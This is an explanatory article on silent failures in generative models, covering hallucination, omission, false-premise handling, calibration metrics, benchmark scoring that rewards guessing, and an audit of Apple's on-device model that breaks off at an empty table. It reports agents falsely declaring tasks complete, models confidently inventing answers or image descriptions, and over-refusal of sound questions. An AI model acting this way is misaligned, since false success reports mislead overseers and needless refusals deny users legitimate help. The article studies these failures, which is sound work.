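# Silent failure in generative models and whether built-in self-validation reduces it

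## What a silent failure is and how it is measured

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples to produce text, images, transcripts or code. It fails silently when it produces a wrong output and the user gets no error message, refusal or warning. Two kinds of check might catch such failures. In self-validation, the model judges its own output without outside evidence, for instance by rereading an answer for mistakes. An external check uses new evidence, such as a retrieved document, a measurement, a test run or a person's knowledge. Developers would gain a lot if self-validation worked, because it needs nothing beyond the model itself.

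Loud and flagged failures are easier to deal with than silent ones. In a loud failure, the program crashes, returns an error message or refuses the request, so the user cannot miss it. A flagged failure is a wrong answer with a warning specific to that answer, such as a wrong date followed by a note that the date is a guess. A notice under every answer that the model can make mistakes does not make a failure flagged, because it appears under right answers too.

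"Hallucination", the common word for content that a model invents, does not mean the same thing as silent failure. An invented citation with a clear warning beside it is a hallucination but a flagged failure, while a medical summary that leaves out a diagnosis can fail silently without inventing anything. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between silent and flagged failures, but bases it on whether the model's computation produces any detectable signal before the output appears. That signal protects people only if some part of the system turns it into a warning or a refusal.

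The difference between loud and silent failure is clearest in computer code, because a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) sorts the errors that language models make when they translate a problem into a formal language for a solver. Some translations do not run, while others run and give the wrong answer. In planning problems, every failed first attempt by the hosted models ran without errors. In constraint problems, 39.1% of the failures reached a solver result. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) describes a business analysis case in which three models were asked for a tool that would maximize the likelihood of a customer response. Two of them built a working tool that optimized total spending instead, and nothing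 on the screen showed the change.

### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

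Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the continuations people actually wrote. It favors true statements only indirectly, to the extent that people write them often enough to leave a statistical trace. The model learns grammar, tone and the usual shape of an answer thoroughly because they recur in millions of documents, but the date of a minor court ruling may appear once or never. The sentence around the date is therefore equally well written whether the date is right or wrong, and readers cannot tell which from the prose. Later training on human ratings shifts the probabilities but keeps the same procedure.

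### Forms

Invented facts are the best-known form of silent failure. AI scribes, for example, draft notes from the audio of medical consultations for a clinician to sign. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two of three commercial scribes recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations.

A user's question can rest on a false premise, and a model that answers it as asked passes the mistake on with added authority. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) includes 350 such questions. One assumes that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for problems such as factoring whole numbers, solves all NP-complete problems, a large class of hard search problems. The best model listed, Claude Opus 4.5, handled 65.7% of the false premises correctly. A deployed on-device model did worse on another set, inventing answers to 69.1% of 110 questions in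 *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026). Extended reasoning does not reliably help. On a set of 100 nonsense questions described by Arena, a site that compares models, it made detection worse in most model families outside Anthropic's.

Whether a model corrects a false premise also depends on the setting. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, once alone and once inside a routine writing task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone and 10% inside a task. Depending on the model, between 19% and 90% of the corrections made when claims stood alone disappeared inside a task. The task prompts discouraged unsolicited comments, so part of the drop occurred because the models followed an instruction, though real users also give such instructions.

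Chen and colleagues argue that the models detect the error but fail to act on it. One open model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned similar improbability to the false words in both settings (correlation 0.96). That alone would show only that the setting didn't change how the model predicted those words. The argument is stronger because the researchers also raised the model's correction rate from 0% to 58.2% by adding a "correction" direction to its internal activations.

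Models that accept images can describe images they never received. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories and counted how often a model described visual details without expressing doubt. The frontier models tested did so more than 60% of the time on average, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt included instructions common in model testing. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common answers. A patient whose image fails to upload could receive such a diagnosis without learning that the model had no image.

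Accuracy scores do not reveal the problem. Without images, four frontier models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they reached with images, because the wording of a question often gives away the answer. A model can therefore choose the right option and still make up the description that supports it.

Omissions are harder to see than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of patient records. The physicians noted 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. One summary did not mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the source notes. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could take in only short records, which explains some of the omissions.

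Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarize 25 hospital stays and used a detector to pick out important sentences that the summaries did not cover. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten of these sentences per stay and confirmed a mean of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, including those that only one of them accepted. A reader can check an invented sentence against the record, but to find an omission they have to go through the whole record and decide what mattered, which the summary was supposed to spare them.

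Speech recognition models can produce text even when a recording contains no speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran a version of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, on 42 clips of an empty room, and it produced words for 61.9% of them. The part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model guided by the audio. When the audio contains no speech, it still generates likely text, such as "thank you for watching" over background music. The rate is far lower in recordings of people talking. A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, as summarized by Zolkepli, found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts, more often for speakers who make long pauses. The rate for audio without speech also varies with the clips used. A 2025 study cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found that 40.3%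 of such inputs produced text.

Agents are models that carry out tasks by running code and using other tools. They can also fail silently through false success, which means reporting that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) describe the expensive case in mechanical design as a part that looks right but has its bolt holes on a circle of the wrong diameter, and comes with the message "done, confidence 0.97."

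### How often users react

A March 2026 analysis of 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, tried to measure how many failures pass without a reaction from the user. Language models tagged signals in each transcript, such as a factual error, false confidence or a correction by the user, and then used the tags to classify whether the conversation had failed. A failure counted as visible if the user corrected the model, complained or repeated the request, and as invisible if the user gave no overt sign of a problem. By this count, 79% of the failures were invisible.

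In the most common patterns, the user leaves without a solution, the model answers a different question from the one the user meant, or the user accepts a confident error. One user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the model named Baltimore and cited the FBI. It gave a figure of 492 homicides for Chicago, compared with the 348 it had given for Baltimore, only when the user asked about Chicago.

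The 79% measures how users behaved, so it is not a silent-failure rate as defined above. A user may leave without objecting even after reading a good warning. The figure also depends on the length of the conversation, since someone who sends a single message has no later turn in which to object. Among conversations with several turns, about half of the failures were invisible.

The same limit applies to the study's test of newer models. The researchers took 2,000 one-message exchanges, replaced the original replies with ones from models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and annotated the exchanges again. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable with only one message from each user, so the fall in the failure rate is the more informative result.

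### Who makes a check, and with what evidence

Adding a check to a model can change who does the checking, what evidence the check uses, or both. People can easily confuse these changes and treat a second opinion as new information.

When a model rereads its own answer, it has no new evidence, so the check is self-validation. A check is external if the evidence comes from outside the model, even when the model still judges its own work. For example, a design agent that has written code for a mechanical part might run the code, receive the dimensions of the finished solid from a geometry program and compare them with the specification. Rodrigues and colleagues tested an arrangement of this kind, in which the agent received the measurements but no verdict on them.

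A separate model can also check an output without any new evidence. Software companies often have a second model, known as a judge, read the output of the first. Fox and colleagues gave such judges a consultation transcript, the same evidence a scribe works from, and two versions of the clinical note, one sound and one with a single planted error. They recorded how often the flawed note got the lower score, which would be 0.5 by chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

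The judge did somewhat better when the prompt had it list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. A more concrete question can therefore improve a check without changing the checker or the evidence, although this check still missed most of the incomplete notes.

Repeated answers are also weak evidence that a model is right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examines coding agents that submitted a wrong repair on all five runs of a task. The five repairs were nearly identical, and the agent had misread the problem in the same way each time. Different models also tended to fail on the same tasks, so agreement from a second model is not fully independent evidence. A person who knows the situation can supply context that these checks lack. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks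 of incident reports from a working agent system. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of failure, though they blocked 87% from recurring. The best detector was a human who read the system's output.

### Counting silent failures

Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks. It gets 70 right and delivers the answers. It gets 12 wrong and delivers those answers too, without a warning. These 12 are the silent failures. It gets another 10 wrong but flags them. It gets the last 8 right but withholds the answers because a check raised a false alarm. Withholding an answer, either by declining to give one or by saying that it is not known, is called abstention.

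| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failures among all tasks | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Silent failures among all failures | 12 / (12 + 10) | 55% |
| Silent failures among delivered answers | 12 / (70 + 12) | 15% |
| Coverage: share of tasks with an answer delivered as right | (70 + 12) / 100 | 82% |
| Claim precision: share of delivered answers that are right | 70 / (70 + 12) | 85% |

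Studies use all of these denominators, often under similar names. Rodrigues and colleagues divide by all attempts. They write the silent-failure rate as

$$\Pr[\,v \wedge d \wedge \neg\text{pass}\,]$$

where $v$ means that the agent produced a valid solid, $d$ that it declared the part done, and "pass" that the part met every requirement. Crashes and honest admissions of failure drop out. The WildChat figure of 79% has all failures as its denominator. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, uses yet another base for the "hallucination rate" in its test of factual knowledge: wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. If the flagged and withheld answers in the example count as abstentions, that rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The same 12 errors thus appear as 12%, 15%, 40% or 55%, and a comparison between two studies means little until the reader knows what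 each one divided by.

The share of failures that are silent can rise even when the system improves. If the system learned to solve the 10 tasks that it now flags, every remaining failure would be silent, and the share would rise from 55% to 100%. Users would get the same number of silent errors as before and more right answers.

A system can also have a low silent-failure rate without being useful. If it withheld every answer, its silent-failure rate and coverage would both be zero, and its claim precision would be undefined because the denominator would be zero. Artificial Analysis therefore reports accuracy alongside its hallucination rate, as well as an index that adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives none for an abstention (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The system in the example would score 70 − 12 = 58, and one that always abstains would score 0.

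Real systems have moved partway toward that extreme. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that its developers had trained on noise so that it would write nothing when nobody spoke. It wrote words on 16.7% of the silent clips, compared with 61.9% for the standard model, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%. The training had made the model less likely to write anything at all. Zolkepli then trained on both noise and synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. The pattern is similar with images. The training in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) stopped a model from describing blank pictures but also made it refuse some valid ones.

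Simple instructions can do even more harm. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, 120 questions with a false premise and 120 sound ones, and told it to point out any false assumption. The model objected to 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions, in one case denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. The instruction made the model object more often without making it much better at choosing when. Reading coverage and claim precision together reveals this kind of trade-off.

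### Calibration and AUROC

Many checks produce a number instead of a verdict. Stated confidence is a model's estimate, given in words or figures when asked, of how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Researchers usually summarize the mismatch as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

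$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.15 in the first group and by 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The best possible ECE is 0, but values much larger than 0.09 occur in practice. In the design tests of Rodrigues and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 without feedback had an average confidence of 0.99, passed 36% of its attempts and had an ECE of 0.67.

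Confidence scores can have a low ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer, its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores can't help decide which answers to withhold. Researchers measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the signal scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

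If a model gives three right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five confidences would change the calibration but not the AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

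A developer turns such a signal into a check by setting a threshold and withholding every answer that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.75, the system in this example delivers two answers, both right, so coverage is 40% and claim precision is 100%. At 0.55 it delivers four answers, one of them wrong, so coverage rises to 80% and claim precision falls to 75%. No threshold delivers all three right answers and neither of the wrong ones, which would take a signal that ranks the answers better.

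## Factual questions: why models guess instead of saying they do not know

The simplest test for silent failure is a factual question that a model has to answer without documents or web search. The model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or say that it does not know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but none of the models gave that answer or said that it did not know. GPT-5 suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

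Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for such answers. Models that learn from text produce false statements even when the text contains none, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes some of the models in their examples.

### From writing text to judging it

The mathematical part concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The authors prove that a model that imitates this text well will make errors even if the text contains no false statements.

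The proof is a reduction. It shows that writing only valid text is at least as hard as deciding whether a finished text is valid, so whatever makes validity difficult to judge also limits how well a model can write only valid text.

A finite set of plausible texts is divided into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. Training text follows a probability distribution $p$ that assigns zero probability to errors. The trained model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate $\text{err}=\hat p(E)$ is the probability that it writes an error.

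Now set an exam in which half the items come from the training text and the other half are errors picked at random, each with equal probability. A language model can take this exam without further training. It accepts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, and rejects it otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of the exam that it gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). Then

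$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta=|\hat p(T)-p(T)|$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability of $T$ under the model and its total probability in the training text, where $T$ is the set of texts the model accepts.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail an exam item:

- The model accepts an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the exam, but the model accepts it only if it would write it with a probability above $1/|E|$. Its errors in writing are therefore at least twice its errors of this kind in the exam.
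- The model rejects a valid text. Training text makes up half the exam, so doubling these mistakes gives the share of training text that the model rejects. The model writes rejected texts about as often as they occur in training, to within $\delta$. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that share, because the model gives each of them a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. Everything else in the share must be errors.

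To apply the formula to a birthday, suppose a model has no information about when a person was born and only dates count as answers. One date is valid and 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below 1/364, so it rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the exam, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate of 364/365 is very slightly higher.

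The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it always says "I don't know." If the training text states birthdays and the model never does, $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound drops below zero. The theorem rules out a model that both matches its training text closely and avoids errors on facts it cannot learn. Pretraining pushes models toward a close match, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

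Later training can break the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy on purpose. The preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The preprint therefore limits its claim that hallucinations are inevitable to models that have only been pretrained.

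### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out a missing one. For such arbitrary facts, the authors replace the exam score with the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, which can be counted in the training data. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. If ten examples include Einstein's birthday five times, a film star's three times and two strangers' once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

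With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on $N$ examples then satisfies

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new from the share of past observations that occurred once. If one in five recorded birthdays occurs once, many others probably do not occur at all, and a model that imitates the confident style of the records will make those up.

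The paper gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This omits correction terms, which matter for smaller training sets. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, the full formula gives a lower bound of 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With one million examples, the bound is only about 8%. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can have an error rate only slightly above the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear once), so for large training sets the bound is nearly the best possible. Country capitals appear very often in training text, so the bound is uninformative for them, and models seldom get them wrong.

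Some errors need a different explanation. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although publications tend to appear many times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models make these errors because they are poor at storing facts that were in their training data. Models can also miscount letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. More facts would not have helped, because V3 struggled with receiving the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

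### How a trained model declines

Later training teaches models to decline some questions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognizable concept. One group of features, labeled "can't answer", was active by default when a user asked a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activated "known entity" features, which suppressed the default, and the model answered. The invented name Michael Batkin did not activate them, and the model replied that it did not know. When the researchers activated the "known entity" features artificially, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

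This suggests how a wrong answer can get past the default. The circuit responds to whether the subject is familiar, even if the model has not learned the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he did not write. The same risk would arise with a person who appears often in the training data but whose birthday appears only once. The evidence comes from one old model, and the researchers said their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

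### Why guessing wins under ordinary scoring

Developers can train models to decline, but models still guess often. Kalai and colleagues point to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. If a model has a probability $q$ of being right, it scores $q$ points on average by guessing and 0 by declining. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, gives a higher average score than declining.

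"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks, or standard tests, that feature in four influential rankings. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests out of 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 points to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user solve the problem. A grader might well put an honest "I don't know" in the lower group.

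Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which the authors consider no substitute. A model that invents every answer but states 0% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. Its failures are still silent unless the user sees the stated confidence and takes it into account.

A test of two OpenAI models shows how ranking models by accuracy affects their answers. Researchers ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model saw the questions once on their own and once with a note saying that only right answers count and that it should make its best guess.

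| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the note, the older o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini comes out slightly ahead. An earlier run for the GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance report that OpenAI publishes with a model, had the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanied the preprint, gives the results of that run. The newer model declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong.

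The table also shows the effect of abstention. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered another 61.7% of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. Abstaining by default therefore lost about one right answer for every ten wrong ones it avoided. Only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers the model gave by default, so it had some ability to identify, without outside evidence, which answers to withhold. It still answered far too often, since more than half of its default answers were wrong.

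### A penalty that makes honesty pay

The remedy is to charge for mistakes. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost $L=t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. A model with a probability $q$ of being right expects

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $q(1-t)-(1-q)t$, which simplifies to $q-t$. Answering therefore pays exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$.

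For $t$ = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2). A model with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. At 75%, answering and declining both have an expected score of 0. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Ordinary accuracy scoring is the case where $t$ is 0 and wrong answers carry no penalty.

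Examiners have long used such penalties, for instance in India's engineering entrance exams and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose that the question itself state the penalty, an approach they later called an open rubric, and that developers build it into the benchmarks that already dominate the rankings instead of creating more separate tests for hallucination. Stating the penalty also settles how to compare cautious and bold models fairly. Otherwise, each is best under some scoring rule, and nobody can say which rule a given question should use. When the penalty is stated, a single model can be best at every threshold by guessing when mistakes carry no penalty and holding back when the penalty is high.

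To test the incentive, Kalai and colleagues added a simple self-validation step to four models on SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and said "I don't know" if they did not. This takes three calls instead of one. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from the accuracy and penalized scores in the paper.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
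|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced silent failures in every model. For each right answer lost, it removed about two wrong ones for Gemini 3 Pro and about four for GPT-5. A developer who looks only at accuracy would still reject the check, because accuracy fell in all four cases.

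Telling the models the scoring rule changed their behavior even without the check. One version of the question offered half credit for "I don't know", which sets the same confidence threshold for answering, 0.5, as a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. When answers were scored with that penalty, the offer raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the rule without the check helped about as much as the check without the rule, and used a fraction of the computation. All four models scored highest with both.

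The paper reports that under open rubrics the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker support for the check because abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of withholding an answer. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering, even though they had been given the rule. Models respond to a stated threshold, but they overestimate how often they meet it.

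### Objections

OpenAI argues that improving accuracy won't eliminate hallucinations, because accuracy can't reach 100%. Some questions have no available answer, no matter how large the model is or how good its search tools are. Search helps with facts that someone has written down, but it also introduces errors of its own.

A language model can avoid hallucination entirely if it abstains often enough. Kalai and colleagues show this with a trivial counterexample to others' claim that hallucination is inevitable in any language model. Their program has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and it returns "I don't know" for everything else. The counterexample is sound, but nobody would want to use such a program for general questions. The preprint also cites other researchers' proofs of a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering the full range of valid output.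 The practical question is how much useful output a model must give up to avoid errors.

In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, published in The Conversation in September 2025, University of Sheffield researcher Wei Xing argued that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Open rubrics partly address this objection, since a developer could set a low confidence threshold for casual use and a high one for medicine or engineering. But a company that chooses the high threshold may still lose customers to one that does not.

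Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. A model that follows stated thresholds still needs a sensible default when nobody states one, and an open-rubric test does not measure that default. Their three categories of right, wrong and withheld also leave out hedged replies such as "I would guess 1912", which may be the most useful kind when the model is half sure.

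The claim that rankings cause models to guess is the least well supported part of the argument. The paper shows that common scoring rules favor guessing and that a useful check scores poorly under them. It does not compare models trained under different scoring rules, so how much of today's guessing comes from the rankings is unknown. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

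### Recent models on AA-Omniscience

The knowledge test that Artificial Analysis runs, AA-Omniscience, already subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it as a test of recall that allows no tools and supplies no background text. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

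$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

A partial answer therefore counts in a model's favor.

Rates for leading models varied widely in autumn 2026. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. In November the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

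These figures depend on the settings. Artificial Analysis now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4%, down from 11%, but it tested the model at medium effort and on version 1.1 of the benchmark. The lower effort, the new questions or both could explain the drop. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published. It warns against comparing scores across versions.

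Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. A model with a hallucination rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 295 of the other 500, so 63% of the answers it gives are right. A model with a rate of 4% gives 20 wrong answers, which is 275 fewer silent failures, and 96% of the answers it gives are right.

Models differ in accuracy, and a more accurate one has fewer chances to guess. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, 79%. It also has the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate is close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. This fits OpenAI's remark that a small model's limits can be easier for it to detect. For example,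 a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Fable 5.2 would still do well with a penalty of 3, scoring about 79 − 36 = 43. A penalty of 9 suits a user who needs 90% certainty. With that penalty, Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 108 = −29, below the 0 that a model would get for never answering. Fable 5.2 might have abstained more if the question had stated the penalty, but its default behavior does not suit a user who needs that much certainty.

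Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and the share of non-hallucinated responses for 5%. This partly meets what Kalai and colleagues ask for. Under these weights, a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate gains from answering one more question only if it has about a two-thirds chance of being right. But this threshold changes with the model's other results, so it does not match any fixed level of caution a user might want.

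Newer models do not always abstain more. Claude Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 with added safety filters. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined only 2% of the questions in this test, fewer than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score did not improve.

Other developers have reduced guessing with little or no loss of right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Google had made a similar change earlier in the year. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 points lower than for Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis measured accuracy at 55% for the newer model and 56% for the older one. Per 1,000 questions,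 the newer model gave roughly 165 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones.

That is a much better ratio than the two-answer check achieved on Gemini 3 Pro, where it prevented only about two mistakes for each right answer lost. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. Google's newer model may also know things the old one did not, which would hide some of the right answers lost to caution. Even so, most of the guesses the newer model gave up were probably wrong.

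## An audit of Apple's on-device model: errors with no visible sign

Most of the models discussed so far run on company servers, where the operator can add a search tool or a second model before an answer reaches the user. Apple ships a language model of roughly 3 billion parameters that runs on the user's device. Developers can build it into their apps, where its output usually goes straight to the screen. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, by Shashwat Pandey, Satwik Pandey and Suresh Raghu, audits this model to find out whether a user, or a developer with few resources, can tell when it is wrong.

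### What the audit found

The auditors gave the same tasks to Apple's model and three open models of similar size. The tasks included 2,900 factual questions, 110 questions with a false premise, 150 sound questions as controls, and 310 harmless texts to summarize, such as emails and news stories. A rule-based program graded the answers. It compared factual answers with a key and searched replies to false-premise questions for phrases used to decline a question or challenge its premise. Each model also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the auditors counted 80 or more as confident.

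| Measure | Apple | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
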